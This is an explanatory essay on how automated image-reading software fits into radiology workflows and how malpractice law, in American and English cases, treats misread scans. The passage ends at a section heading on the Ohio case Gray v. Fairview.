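# Machine vision in radiology and malpractice: how courts and commentators have treated automated image reading

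## What does the software do, and what must an injured patient prove?

Automated image reading, or machine vision, uses software to analyse a medical image and report or mark suspected disease. Hospitals use it mostly in radiology, where physicians interpret X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The first commercial product, for mammograms, went on sale in the United States in 1998. Current products also mark bleeding in the brain, blocked arteries and tumours in many parts of the body.

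Medical malpractice is a part of negligence law that lets a patient recover money from a practitioner whose substandard care caused an injury. Claims against radiologists often concern a miss, meaning a finding present on the image that the radiologist did not report. If software also analysed the image, the court has a second reading and must decide how much weight, if any, to give it.

### One head CT, from scanner to signed report

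Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department after a fall, confused and with a headache. The physician orders a CT of the head to look for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). A technologist takes the scan, and the images go into a worklist, the queue from which radiologists take their cases. A radiologist scrolls through the slices, dictates the findings and signs a report, and the emergency physician acts on it. Delay can be dangerous, since nearly half of the deaths from such bleeding occur within the first 24 hours, according to *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018). How long a scan waits depends heavily on whether the ordering physician marked it "stat" or "routine".

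Software can first enter this sequence at the worklist. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, has a separate class for triage software. The FDA's *Product Classification* defines this software as moving urgent scans forward or notifying a clinician, without giving any other information from its analysis of the image. A radiologist alerted to a possible bleed, for example, still has to look for it on the scan.

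The time saved varies a good deal. In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), software analysed 8,723 head CTs and flagged 1,829 of them. Radiologists opened flagged outpatient scans about ten hours sooner than unflagged ones, and flagged inpatient scans 37.5 minutes sooner. For emergency patients the difference was 12.5 minutes, which could be due to chance. The gain was largest where scans were being read with the least urgency. Some of it may not come from the software, because physicians may already have marked sicker patients' scans as urgent. Moving one scan forward also moves others back, and many departments now run several triage products at once. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA built a queueing simulation of such departments in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) because the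 combined effect on waiting times remained poorly understood.

An unflagged scan stays in the queue, and clinicians may mistake the absence of a flag for a normal result. The FDA had reports that some clinicians may not have understood the purpose of triage software for large vessel occlusion (a clot blocking a major artery of the brain). The agency warned them that the software cannot rule out a blockage and does not replace a physician's interpretation, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*.

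Detection software enters next, during the reading itself, and marks a place on the image. The FDA's 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection distinguishes these products from diagnostic software, which also estimates, for instance, how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. On head CTs the mark is usually a coloured overlay. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a national network that reads scans remotely with such an overlay. The radiologists remained responsible for the final interpretation. Some complained that the overlay reached them only after they had dictated the report, which leaves a flag on file that the radiologist never saw while reading.

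A department can also hold back the software's results until the radiologist has formed an opinion, so that the software serves as a second reading. This was the original procedure in mammography. In *Computer-aided detection in mammography* (2006), Ulissey describes a year in which he and a colleague read nearly 13,000 screening mammograms, first without the software and then again at the places it had marked. Reading sixty mammograms this way took about 75 minutes instead of an hour. They called back 7.7% of the women for more tests instead of 6.5%, and found over 19% more cancers than in their first readings. The order of the readings also has legal consequences, because a radiologist who reads first can record an opinion that the software did not influence.

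Some newer products draft text for the radiology report. In June 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts preliminary report text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds the agency's review but does not by itself permit sale.

Finally, software can read alone. The FDA's 2022 guidance describes a hypothetical product that would identify normal MRI scans so that no clinician needs to interpret them. (The guidance calls this "computer-triage", which is confusing because the triage products now on the market only reorder the queue or send an alert.) Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the Berlin company Vara obtained European Union clearance for an actual product, which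 reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. If the software missed a cancer on one of those mammograms, there would be no human reader to blame, though most malpractice law presupposes one.

### Hand-designed features and learned ones

Products from 1998 and 2026 do similar jobs by different means. For the older generation, called computer-aided detection (CAD), engineers chose features, which are measurable properties of an image region such as its brightness, its outline or the spacing of small calcium deposits. A rule called a classifier combined these measurements into a score for how suspicious each region was, and the software marked the regions that scored above a threshold.

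Most current systems use deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple calculations. Developers supply a large number of images with labels ("bleed", "no bleed"), and the training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. No engineer specifies what blood looks like. Older systems also learned from labelled cases, but their training mainly set the weights and thresholds for features that people had already picked. The newer method is more flexible, but its results are harder to explain. Jorstad (2020), in *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine*, calls this the "black box" problem: as the layers multiply, even the programmers lose the ability to retrace how the network reached its output. An engineer could tell a court which measurements led a CAD product to mark a spot on a mammogram, but may be unable to give a comparable explanation for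 a neural network's output.

CAD spread quickly after Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, began to pay for it in 2002. By 2016, Jorstad reports, radiologists used some form of it for 92% of screening mammograms in the United States. Newer AI systems are numerous, but their use is less even. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a software vendor's guide, counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a national survey, found that 81% of American departments specialising in brain and spine imaging reported using AI, mainly for stroke. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of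 215 breast radiologists used AI for cancer detection. In a 2025 survey by a British teleradiology company, 57% of 708 radiologists in 50 countries said they did not use AI routinely, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists*. These surveys asked different questions of different groups, and a department can own a product that many of its radiologists seldom use, but the results suggest that AI is neither universal nor rare in radiology.

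### How often the flags are wrong

Four rates describe the errors of such software, and lawyers and radiologists easily confuse them. For example, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% might read 1,000 head CTs, 50 of which show a bleed.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed present | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No bleed | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 93 | about 907 | 1,000 |

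Sensitivity is the share of scans with disease that the software flags, here 45 of 50. Specificity is the share of scans without disease that it leaves unflagged, here about 902 of 950. Both rates group scans by whether disease is present, but a radiologist reading a scan knows only whether the software flagged it, and so needs rates that group scans by flag. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, here 48 of 93, or about half. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that do contain disease, here 5 of 907, or roughly one in 180.

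Software that classifies 95% of scans correctly can therefore be wrong in half of its flags. The reason is that healthy scans outnumber diseased ones by nineteen to one, so that even a small error rate among the healthy yields as many flags as a high success rate among the sick. If *p* is the share of scans with disease, then

false discovery rate = (1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − specificity)(1 − *p*) + sensitivity × *p*].

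With the same software, about 85% of flags are wrong if 10 in 1,000 scans show a bleed. If 200 in 1,000 do, 18% of flags are wrong, but the false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that show a bleed, rises to about one in 40.

A maker's test results can therefore be true and still mislead a hospital. *Accuracy and time efficiency of a novel deep learning algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 94.9% for a prototype that detects brain bleeds, close to the values in the example. Its overall accuracy of 91.2% is possible only if about four in five test scans contained a bleed. In a collection like that, fewer than 2% of the flags would be wrong. In an ordinary emergency department, where bleeds are far rarer, the same prototype would raise many false alarms.

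In *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting*, Scaringi, McTaggart and colleagues (2025) report that software for detecting large vessel occlusion was as accurate in their emergency department as advertised. Users still thought it inaccurate, because so many of its flags were false. The paper recommends telling radiologists the false discovery rate at the local prevalence of the disease. Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed 65 radiologists about software that detects brain bleeds, and only 12 found false alerts infrequent enough to be acceptable.

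Such figures have two limits as evidence in court. The software computes a score for each scan, and its sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the threshold someone chooses for a flag; a lower threshold catches more bleeds but also causes more false alarms. The rates also describe a population of scans, so a jury cannot tell from a false discovery rate of one half whether the flag on this patient's scan deserved a closer look.

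### The four elements of a malpractice claim

Suppose the radiologist reports no bleeding in the man who fell, the hospital sends him home, and he collapses the next day. Surgeons remove a large clot, but he has a permanent disability. The first scan turns out to show a thin crescent of blood along the inside of his skull. To win damages from the radiologist, he must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and failing to prove any one of them defeats his claim.

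A radiologist who undertakes to interpret a patient's scan owes that patient reasonable care, even if the two never meet, and this duty is seldom in dispute.

Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner of the same specialty in the same circumstances. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) describes the standard for radiologists as the knowledge, skill and judgment of a reasonably prudent radiologist. The exact wording varies by state. The standard does not require perfection, and competent radiologists do miss things, so the crescent on the scan does not by itself prove breach. The man must show that a competent radiologist with the same images and clinical information would have reported it. Many states also protect a physician who followed the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. In England,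 under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if he or she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, although courts have since held that the body's opinion must withstand logical analysis.

To prove causation, a patient must show that the injury would not have happened anyway. If surgery on the first night would probably have spared him the disability, the miss caused it. If the bleeding was already beyond treatment, he cannot recover damages even for a careless reading, though some states allow a claim for the loss of a chance of a better outcome. Causation is especially hard to prove in complaints about a worklist. A patient whose scan the software failed to move forward would have to prove that the lost time changed the result, which would usually be difficult if the difference was close to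 the 12.5 minutes found for emergency scans.

Damage means actual harm, such as medical costs, lost earnings, pain or disability. If the crescent had dissolved on its own without causing symptoms, the patient would have no claim, even if the miss was obvious.

The patient must prove each element of the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Jurors cannot read a CT, so in nearly all cases the patient needs expert witnesses. A radiologist testifies about what a competent reader would have seen and done, and a neurosurgeon often testifies about what earlier treatment would have achieved. The defence calls its own experts, who may say that the crescent looked like a common scanner artefact. The jury must then choose between specialists who disagree about the image, so a software reading might appeal to either side because it seems neutral.

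These elements keep the same form when software has analysed the scan. AJMC notes that American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists takes the same view of its own members in a consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows*. Claims against the software's maker fall under product liability, which has its own rules.

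### Why so few claims leave a precedent

Few malpractice claims reach a verdict. Patients abandon many, judges dismiss others, and patients who receive money nearly always get it through a settlement. Both sides have reason to avoid trial. The patient's lawyer, who typically works for a share of the recovery, must pay expensive experts in advance and gets nothing back after a loss. The physician's insurer may prefer a known sum to the risk that a jury will sympathise with a disabled plaintiff.

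A settlement is a private contract that commonly requires confidentiality and admits no fault, and no judge rules on whether the radiologist should have heeded a flag. A trial often adds little more, because the jury gives no reasons for its verdict and the verdict binds only the parties. Precedent comes from the written opinions of appellate courts, which consider only the points of law that a losing party raises, often about evidence or procedure. An opinion may also come years after the scan, and by then the hospital may well have replaced the software in dispute.

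## How often are scans misread, and when is a misreading negligent?

There are so few precedents that expert witnesses do most of the arguing over whether a miss was excusable. They can draw on nearly eighty years of research, beginning with work on tuberculosis, into how often competent readers make mistakes.

### Five readers and 1,256 chests

In the 1940s health officials X-rayed whole populations to find people with tuberculosis, and they wanted to know which kind of film worked best. For *Tuberculosis Case Finding* (1947), Birkelo, Chamberlain and colleagues X-rayed all 1,256 people in a Veterans' Administration institution four times each, once on conventional large celluloid film and once in each of three other formats. Five radiologists and chest specialists met to agree on their terms, then read every set independently. Two or three months later they reread the conventional films.

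The readings varied more between readers than between film formats. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, reports that one reader found signs suggestive of tuberculosis on 100 of the conventional films and another on roughly half as many. Individual readers were also inconsistent. On his first pass, "Reader N" missed 22% of the conventional films that he called positive on his second. He missed between 24% and 30% of his positive cases in the other formats, only slightly more, which suggests that much of the disagreement across formats came from his own inconsistency.

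The study had no independent proof of who was ill. Yerushalmy therefore pooled the 20 readings of each person (five readers, four films) and counted as positive anyone whom a majority of the readings called positive. That gave 62 people. In 21 of them, every reader saw the disease on every film. For the other 41, a single reading missed it with an average probability of 0.276. If that probability were the same for every reader, film and lesion, the chance that exactly *k* of the 20 readings were positive would be

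P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × 0.724^*k* × 0.276^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* readings out of 20. The observed counts fitted this formula tolerably well. With only 41 people the test is weak, and the true chance of a miss was probably higher, since a lesion that most readings missed counted as no lesion at all. Still, the result is a useful one to have in mind in a malpractice case. Some lesions no competent reader missed, and others a competent reader missed more than one time in four, largely by chance.

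On the same assumptions, two independent readers would both miss such a lesion less than 8% of the time. In the same journal issue, Francis Weber, head of the federal Tuberculosis Control Division, mentioned a proposal that at least two people read every survey film. He also warned against overinterpreting the figures, because the lesions in these surveys were small and subtle, and X-rays showed almost all gross disease.

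### Thirty per cent or four per cent

L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist, pressed these findings on his colleagues. *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949) and his later papers compared radiology with the rest of medicine, which did no better. For example, eight experienced internists agreed only 15% of the time about the simplest signs of emphysema, and 59 hospital laboratories got 28% of their chemical analyses wrong. *Studies on the accuracy of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1959) gave figures that radiologists still cite. Experienced readers missed 30% of the chest films that showed disease, reported disease on 2% of those that did not, and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20% of the time. A friend of Garland's, a professor of radiology, hoped he would drop the subject because it was bad for morale.

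Garland also saw that the same performance yields very different error rates depending on what one divides by. Suppose that 10 films in 100 show disease, and that a reader misses three of them and wrongly reports disease on two of the other 90. The reader has made five mistakes in 100 films, an error rate of 5%. But of the ten people who were ill, the reader missed three, which is 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of films with disease,

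errors per film = *p* × (share of diseased films missed) + (1 − *p*) × (share of healthy films misreported).

Garland's error rates of 30% for films that show disease and 2% for the rest give an overall error rate of 4.8% when one film in ten shows disease and 3.4% when one in twenty does.

Studies of ordinary practice have found error rates between 3% and 5%. A University of Texas review of readings from six community hospitals found errors in 4.4%. A trial of the Radpeer peer-review programme, with more than 250 radiologists and 20,000 examinations, found 3% to 3.5%, and a study of 26 radiologists and 6,703 cases found 3.48%. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who has written at length on malpractice, gives averages of 3% to 5% in daily work and 30% in retrospective studies. The same review calculates that a 4% rate would mean about 40 million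 errors a year worldwide.

Newer equipment has not clearly reduced errors. In a 2010 study, three experienced specialists reread 90 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They disagreed with one another on 26% of the scans and with their own earlier readings on 32%. Bruno, Abujudeh and Walker's *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* (2015) concluded that the overall error rate did not appear to have changed since researchers first estimated it in the 1960s. A lecture in Medality's *Epidemiology of Errors*, a course for radiologists, gives the familiar error rates of 3% to 4% on the usual mix of cases and up to 30% on abnormal examinations alone.

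The lower figure is somewhat suspect because peer review counts an error only if a second radiologist, looking at a colleague's old case, notices it, so it misses any lesion that both overlook. The count can also include correct readings, because the reviewer records a disagreement and may be the one who is wrong. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, which also traces the history of research on human patients, reserves the word "error" for readings that a proper reference standard contradicts. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* points out that often no such standard exists, and the consensus of other radiologists has to serve instead. The rates also do not measure harm, since colleagues correct many of these errors quickly and many others make no difference to the patient.

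A defence expert who cites an error rate of 30% and a plaintiff's expert who cites 4% may be describing the same radiologist. The 30% figure is the relevant one for a patient who turned out to have disease, but it comes from sets of films on which disease was often faint.

### Failures to see and failures to interpret

Researchers estimate that 60% to 70% of reading errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist did not notice the abnormality. The rest are cognitive, meaning that the radiologist noticed something but misinterpreted it, perhaps by mistaking a tumour for a scar. *Understanding and Confronting Our Mistakes* attributes most missed diagnoses to perceptual or cognitive errors rather than to the scanner's physical limits. Kim and Mansfield divide errors more finely, into twelve classes that include faulty reasoning and lack of knowledge. The most common is failure to report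 an abnormality that is present, according to *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples*.

No one has fully explained why trained people miss things that are obvious to them a day later. When Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes, they found that the radiologists had looked straight at abnormalities, sometimes several times, without noticing them. RSNA's *Human Error In Radiology* reports that the radiologist Michael Bruno, who co-wrote the 2015 review, takes this as evidence that most such misses do not come from laziness or haste.

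Some circumstances do make misses more likely. Radiologists who have found one abnormality tend to stop looking, an effect known as satisfaction of search. In one experiment readers reported 75% of the abnormalities on examinations that had one or two of them, but only 41% on examinations with three or more. Radiologists also read the previous report before or during their own reading, and tend to repeat its mistakes. (Automation bias is a similar deference, to a machine's output.)

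### Ultrasound and the image nobody took

In ultrasound, a sonographer moves a probe over the body, watches a live picture and saves selected frames or short clips, which a physician usually interprets afterwards. A CT scanner records a whole region slice by slice, so a reviewer can look again at any part of it years later, but the reviewer of an ultrasound has only what the sonographer saved. If the probe never passed over a fetus's left hand, neither a reviewer nor software can later discover that fingers are missing. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* suggests that this incomplete record may be why so few complaints about cancer imaging involve ultrasound, even though doctors often order it first.

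Yet many lawsuits concern ultrasound in pregnancy. Macones, Lev-Toaff and colleagues (1989) report in *Legal aspects of obstetric sonography* that obstetric cases made up 80% of sonography suits. The longest record comes from Roger Sanders, an American physician who tracked this litigation for more than 19 years. Ridley summarises the series Sanders published in 2003 in *OB ultrasound still tops litigation list*. Of its 76 cases, 62 were obstetric, nine gynaecological and four abdominal, with one left over. In 43 the complaint was that someone had missed a condition completely, and 27 of those concerned fetal anomalies. Nine involved a misinterpreted study. In a typical one, an ultrasound late in pregnancy put the fetus at 36 to 39 weeks without any warning that dating is inaccurate at that stage, and after delivery the baby had the lung disease or brain bleeding of a premature infant. One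 report left out the word "no" before "intrauterine device".

In the 1980s, the most common subject of a suit was ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo implants outside the womb. Suits over missed anomalies were uncommon because the images were too crude to show them. Cases of "invented lesions", which surgeons looked for and did not find, were also more common then, which Sanders blamed on primitive equipment. By 2002 only three cases were of that kind, and the anomalies that experts most often recognised in retrospect were spina bifida, hydrocephalus (fluid on the brain) and blocked urinary tracts. Sanders thought that litigation had grown because the images had become easier to interpret and people expected more of them.

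These counts cover only cases that Sanders himself had seen as an expert witness since 1997, half of them for each side, so they don't measure how often ultrasound goes wrong. They tilt towards obstetrics partly because he had given up abdominal ultrasound in 1998, though the 1989 figure shows the same tilt. Sanders also attributed it to obstetricians' heavy reliance on ultrasound and the large damages for an injured infant.

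The lack of an image is not always a good defence, because professional guidelines list the views that an obstetric ultrasound should document. Sanders observed that the guidelines protect an operator who took every required image and found nothing, but expose one who failed to take them all. To establish breach when a required image is missing, a plaintiff can show that a competent operator would have taken it, and need not prove that the anomaly was visible on the saved images. *Failure to diagnose pregnant woman's fetal defects* describes a case in which the report of a 2008 anatomy scan did not confirm whether the fetus had arms and legs. The hospital settled, and a jury returned a $4.5 million verdict on the claims against the sonographer and the supervising physician.

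Dividing the work between a sonographer and a physician creates a further risk. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Ultrasound errors to avoid* (2019) describes a pregnancy in which the sonographer noted, on three of four ultrasounds, structural irregularities that needed further evaluation. The physician told the patient that all was normal, and the baby was born with a cleft palate, a club foot and other anomalies. The physician admitted in the litigation to not reviewing images. Failing to review images is far easier to call negligent than reviewing them and missing an abnormality.

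### Claims and complaints about other scans

For radiology as a whole, the figures come from bodies that handle complaints. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an annual report on complaints against radiologists in France, which found that allegations of medical error affected one radiologist in 20. It also cites an American analysis of a decade of complaints, in which cancer imaging accounted for the largest share, from 40% to as much as 80% when the analysis focused on serious harm. Mammography and CT were the scans most often involved.

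In April 2025 Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the National Health Service, reported on scan-related failings. According to *Repeated failures in scan interpretation is costing lives ombudsman warns* (2025), a summary by the law firm Duncan Lewis, the Ombudsman had upheld more than 40 complaints about such failings, wholly or in part, in the four years since an earlier report on the subject. Failure to identify abnormalities was among the most frequent problems. The Ombudsman does not decide negligence, so an upheld complaint is not a successful malpractice claim.

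All these numbers are small compared with an estimated 40 million errors a year. Very few misreadings can lead to a claim, and those that do are heavily skewed towards cancers and injured infants.

### When an error is a breach

The radiologist's failure to report the crescent of blood on the head CT of the man who fell does not by itself prove a breach of the duty of care. But the fact that errors are inevitable does not mean that this one was excusable. Similarly, every driver sometimes fails to notice a cyclist, yet a driver who does so at a junction is usually still liable.

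Because the standard of care is objective, the eye-tracking research helps the defence less than it first appears to. Even if a radiologist was attentive, looked straight at the crescent and failed to register it for reasons that neuroscience cannot yet explain, a court would compare the reading with what a competent colleague would have reported. If the crescent resembled the 21 cases in Yerushalmy's study that every reader caught every time, the miss looks like a breach. If it resembled the other 41, more than a quarter of expert readings would have missed it too, and it is hard to say that all those readers fell below the standard of their own profession. Most disputes are about which group the image belongs to.

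New York has a standard jury instruction that a doctor is not liable for a mere "error in judgment". In *Burns v Sobieraj* (2026), a case in the New York Appellate Division, the patient's expert testified that the doctor should have identified an abnormality on a series of lung X-rays as potentially cancerous. The trial judge gave the instruction, and the jury found no negligence. The appellate judges ordered a new trial. They held that the instruction belongs only in cases where the doctor considered several medically acceptable alternatives and chose one, and they found no evidence that this doctor had done so. Jurors who heard the instruction might conclude that a doctor who used his best judgment could not be liable, even if his reading fell below accepted standards.

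This seems right, at least for failures to see. A radiologist who does not notice a shadow has not chosen between two readings of the scan. The decision does not make every miss negligent, though, because at the new trial the patient still has to prove that the reading departed from the accepted standard of care.

### Penney, Muller and the Bolam test

English judges have also had difficulty applying the *Bolam* test of accepted practice to misread images. Under that test, a doctor's conduct is judged against what a responsible body of doctors accepts, and *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) added that the accepted practice must be logical. The test suits a choice between two treatments, but it is awkward to apply to a missed cancer because no responsible body of doctors accepts overlooking cancer as a practice.

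The leading decision is the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999, often cited as 2000, the year it was reported). It concerned cervical smears, but judges have since applied it to radiology. Screeners had reported four slides from three women as negative, and all three women later developed invasive cancer and needed a hysterectomy. The screeners, who were not pathologists, examined slides under a microscope and passed anything doubtful to a checker, who could pass it on to a pathologist. At trial the defence experts accepted that the slides were not normal, or at least not clearly normal, but said a competent screener at the time could have called them negative. The trial judge found *Bolam* "ill-fitting" because the defence was trying to excuse a mistake rather than justify a practice.

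The Court of Appeal kept the test but narrowed its reach. It set the trial judge three questions:

1. What was there to see on the slide?
2. Could a screener exercising reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who was aware of it have treated the slide as negative?

The first is a question of fact, so *Bolam* does not apply. If the experts disagree about what the slide shows, the judge must decide who is right on the balance of probabilities, and a defendant whose reading is rejected cannot rely on the respectable body of opinion that supported it. Only the other two questions concern the standard of care, and they correspond closely to the researchers' distinction between failing to see and failing to interpret.

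The experts agreed that Mrs Penney's slide showed four or five inflamed groups of abnormal-looking cells, and none argued that a screener could reasonably have overlooked them. The third question was whether a screener who saw them could reasonably have reported the slide as negative. The defence experts accepted in evidence that a screener should report a slide as negative only with "absolute confidence", yet maintained that a screener could have passed this one. The judge thought these positions incompatible and held that the defence opinion failed the *Bolitho* requirement of logic. The appeal judges agreed.

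In *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal*, Dyer (1999) reported that the Department of Health supported the appeal, at an estimated cost of £500,000, because it feared that the judgment would demand unattainable accuracy and endanger the national screening programme. The Department argued that some misses had to be compatible with good practice, because national standards published in 1996 allowed for false negatives on 5% to 15% of abnormal smears. The judges saw no inconsistency between those standards and the judgment. According to a background report that both sides had agreed, a competent screener may well miss a few subtle cells but should not miss significant numbers of abnormal ones. An average false-negative rate covers both kinds of slide, so it cannot show whether a particular woman's slide had a few subtle cells or significant numbers of abnormal ones.

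It would be a mistake to apply the "absolute confidence" standard to radiologists unchanged. The phrase came from the experts' description of the screener's job, in which doubt did little harm because someone more skilled would look next. The judges reckoned that at worst the woman would suffer some anxiety and a repeat smear. A radiologist is usually the last person to read the scan, and if he or she is in doubt, the next step may be more radiation or a needle in the lung. An Irish trial judge adopted the phrase in Ruth Morrissey's case, which was also about cervical slides, and Business Post's *There’s no need to panic over cervical screening judgment* relates that this caused some anxiety among doctors. Ireland's Supreme Court explained in 2020 that the legal test was still that of the ordinary competent professional, and that the evidence showed such a screener would require absolute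 confidence.

In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), Mr Justice Kerr criticised the *Bolam* test more directly. According to the barristers' chambers 12KBW (2017), a pathologist had examined a biopsy from a wound on the sole of a man's foot and diagnosed a non-malignant ulcer, but it was a malignant melanoma. Kerr called this a "pure diagnosis" case. He reasoned that when doctors disagree about treatment, both sides may in a sense be right, because they can weigh risks and benefits differently. But when experts disagree about whether a misreading was negligent, he said, they "cannot both be right", and the judge should decide between them without deferring to either. *Penney* bound him, however, and he concluded "with some regret" that he could reject the defence expert's opinion only if it was illogical or otherwise indefensible.

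According to Braithwaite's *A review of recent clinical negligence cases* (2017), Kerr rejected the defence expert's opinion because the expert had applied the wrong legal test. The two approaches may therefore differ little in practice. Kerr remarked that, for a misreading, the *Bolam* question is hard to distinguish from whether a professional using reasonable skill and care would have made the error. The remaining difference is how much a judge must find wrong with the defence expert's evidence. Under *Penney*, it is not enough that the other expert was more persuasive. *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), a commentary by barristers in Quarterly Medical Law Review, finds similar unease in a later judgment about CT scans.

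That judgment, the High Court's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), is an example of a wrong reading that was not negligent. About ten weeks after a woman had her appendix out, a CT showed a mass in her abdomen. The radiologist reported that it was most likely an omental infarction, a patch of dead fatty tissue that usually heals by itself. She later needed surgery for an abscess caused by a rare bacterial infection. The judge first decided, using all the later evidence, that the mass had probably been infection all along. He then set that hindsight aside and held that the report had been reasonable at the time. The features fitted an infarction, the radiologist had written "most likely" and not "certainly", and an immediate biopsy would have carried risks of its own. It also mattered that the patient's expert had put the mass in the wrong part of the abdomen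 and had seen only three omental infarctions in his career, whereas the defence expert saw three or four a year.

The radiologists lost in the High Court's *KJY v University College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), where the error was failing to see an abnormality. Two doctors had read three abdominal X-rays of a newborn boy who was choking on his feeds. The images also showed that his hips were out of alignment, but nobody noticed until he was 14 months old. The defence expert said the signs were evident only in retrospect and too subtle for anyone to be expected to report. By the end of the trial, both sides accepted that a radiologist must examine the whole image with equal care, including parts unrelated to the reason for the scan, and must report possible abnormalities as well as definite ones. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* reports that the judge found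 both doctors in breach because they should have reported an image that gave grounds for suspicion, even though they did not have to diagnose the hip condition.

Failures to interpret can be negligent, as well as failures to see. The screeners in *Penney* lost over a slide whose abnormality anyone would have seen. But interpretation leaves more room for reasonable disagreement. According to NHS Resolution's *Case of note*, the dispute in *Spellman v Portsmouth Hospitals* (2024), another claim that failed, was partly over how severe a finding on a spinal MRI was, and the judge thought the difference in grading fell within what a radiologist could reasonably report.

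### Reading the old scan without the answer

The defence in *KJY* failed on its facts, but the hindsight bias it relied on is real. People who know where disease later appeared find it easier to see on the earlier image, and they tend to believe they would have seen it without that knowledge. In a 1993 study, Harvey and colleagues reviewed the earlier mammograms of women in whom mammography had since detected a breast cancer too small to feel. Reviewers who did not know the outcome found evidence of cancer on 41% of the earlier mammograms, compared with 75% for reviewers who did, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. A 1983 study of lung cancer screening found that 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, in one case from 53 months before.

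An expert witness normally has the same advantage as the second group of reviewers. A lawyer sends the scan with a letter explaining that the patient has cancer, and often includes later images that show it plainly. The expert's honest opinion that any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour may therefore be weak evidence. Defence experts have the same knowledge, but they have a motive to resist its influence.

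The usual remedy is a blinded review, in which the lawyer gives the scan to radiologists who do not know the outcome, along with the clinical information the original radiologist had, and asks for an ordinary report. Ideally the scan is mixed with others, most of them normal, because a radiologist who receives a single scan from a law firm will guess that it contains a missed finding and search it harder than radiologists do in routine work. If the patient had several scans over the years, the expert can instead read them in chronological order and write down an opinion on each before opening the next. This is cheaper, but the expert still knows that something went wrong.

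Blinding does not settle how many readers must find the lesion. If one blinded reader reports it, that shows only that it could be seen. Suppose that five competent radiologists read a film showing a lesion of Yerushalmy's harder kind, which each has a 72.4% chance of noticing. All five will report it only about one time in five (0.724⁵ ≈ 0.2), so the panel will usually be divided even though every member is competent. Neither American nor English law specifies what share of readers must find a lesion for missing it to be a breach. Experts can therefore argue over what a panel's result means, but it is still better evidence than one expert's opinion about what he or she would have noticed.

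Judges who sit without a jury can explain how they dealt with hindsight. The trial judge in *Penney* reminded himself to disregard the fact that all three women had developed cancer, and the judge in *Brady* separated what the mass was from what the radiologist could have known. American jurors may see the scan enlarged on a screen with an arrow pointing to the tumour. Because they give no reasons for their verdict, nobody can tell afterwards whether they set hindsight aside.

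A working relationship with the defendant, like hindsight, can colour an expert's view. The Court of Appeal case *EXP v Barker* (2017) concerned a neuroradiologist's failure to report an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the brain. His expert had worked closely with him and had not properly disclosed this. The trial judge gave that expert's evidence little weight, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

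A blind second reading that repeats a miss ought to be strong evidence for the defence, but it needs a record of what the reader received and how closely he or she looked at it. In *Penney*, a laboratory in Birmingham had reviewed one of the women's slides in 1996 and again reported it as negative. The trial judge was not persuaded, because he had no evidence of how the laboratory had carried out the review and suspected that it had been only a rapid rescreening.

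## What have courts decided when a computer's reading was part of the case?

While preparing for a trial in Ohio in December 2002, a defence lawyer used software to get a second reading of an old film. The patient had accused a radiologist of missing her breast cancer. The Ohio Court of Appeals' decision in the case, *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp* (2004), is the clearest so far on whether a jury may hear about a computer's analysis of a medical image. The judges settled a question about hearsay but did not decide a harder one about reliability.

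### The film, the experts and the missing mark

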